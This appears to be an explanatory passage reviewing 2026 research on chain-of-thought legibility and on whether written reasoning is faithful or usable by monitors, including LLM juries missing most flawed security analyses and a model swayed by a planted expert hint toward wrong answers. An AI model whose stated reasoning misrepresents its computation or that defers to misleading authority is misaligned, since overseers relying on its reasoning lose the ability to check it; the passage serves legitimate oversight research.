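Even sensible, correct reasoning can skip steps that its reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this by giving one model's written reasoning to a weaker model. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each piece off at various points, from 2% through to the end, and had two small models continue from there. They scored each model's reasoning by how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all the cuts. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all the larger models had solved.

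| Model | Accuracy | Usefulness to weaker models (rank of 12) | Brevity (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

The two most accurate models wrote some of the least useful reasoning, but the next two ranked first and third for usefulness. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, so the paper overstates the pattern when it says that the best performers rank lowest. Usefulness was more strongly correlated with length, at 0.68, presumably because longer reasoning leaves less out. Longer text also has more room to mention the answer early, but removing the text after the answer first appeared left the ranking much the same.

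The researchers then planted errors in the reasoning and asked small models to judge whether it was correct. In mathematics, when the small models flagged an error, they were more often right if the reasoning came from a model with a high usefulness score (a correlation of 0.90). In science, this link disappeared after controlling for the length of the reasoning. Unlike finding a wrong step in a calculation, which takes attention, finding a false claim about chemistry takes knowledge of chemistry that more explicit reasoning may not supply.

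The study left out closed models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. It also had no human participants, so the results concern what a small model can use, and a person may need different things. The results suggest that whether a step is too large depends on the reader.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

People who want to oversee a model through its written reasoning tend to ask whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. They may also ask whether it is monitorable, meaning that a person or another model can use it to detect something they care about, such as a mistake. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

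In the first case, a language model looked for security flaws in code. Some evidence suggested that its stated reasoning was connected to its computation. Removing one pattern associated with "this code has a flaw" from the model's internal values changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. A jury of three other models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

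The jury unanimously accepted an analysis that wrongly claimed hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so nothing overflows. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. These monitors have much the same weakness as the judges in Yudkowsky's essay prize. Newer models would probably do better, as Li and colleagues grant.

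In the second case, a model answered factual questions after reading a hint that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the model had followed the hint. It could have done so without the reasoning, because the answers that followed the hint were the wrong ones it had recommended. The monitor was also given the correct answers, which nobody would have for a judgment that people can't check. About 73% of the written reasoning mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a specific place in the network where the hint took effect all failed.

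Neither case cleanly separates the two properties, because the first offers little evidence that the reasoning was faithful and the second doesn't establish whether it was. The properties are still distinct, since a perfectly faithful account can be too difficult for its reader, and an invented one can happen to contain the clue a monitor needs.

Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning to list the links the claim depends on and record whether anyone has tested each one: from the computation to the text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Their results would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but would not support showing students the text as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.
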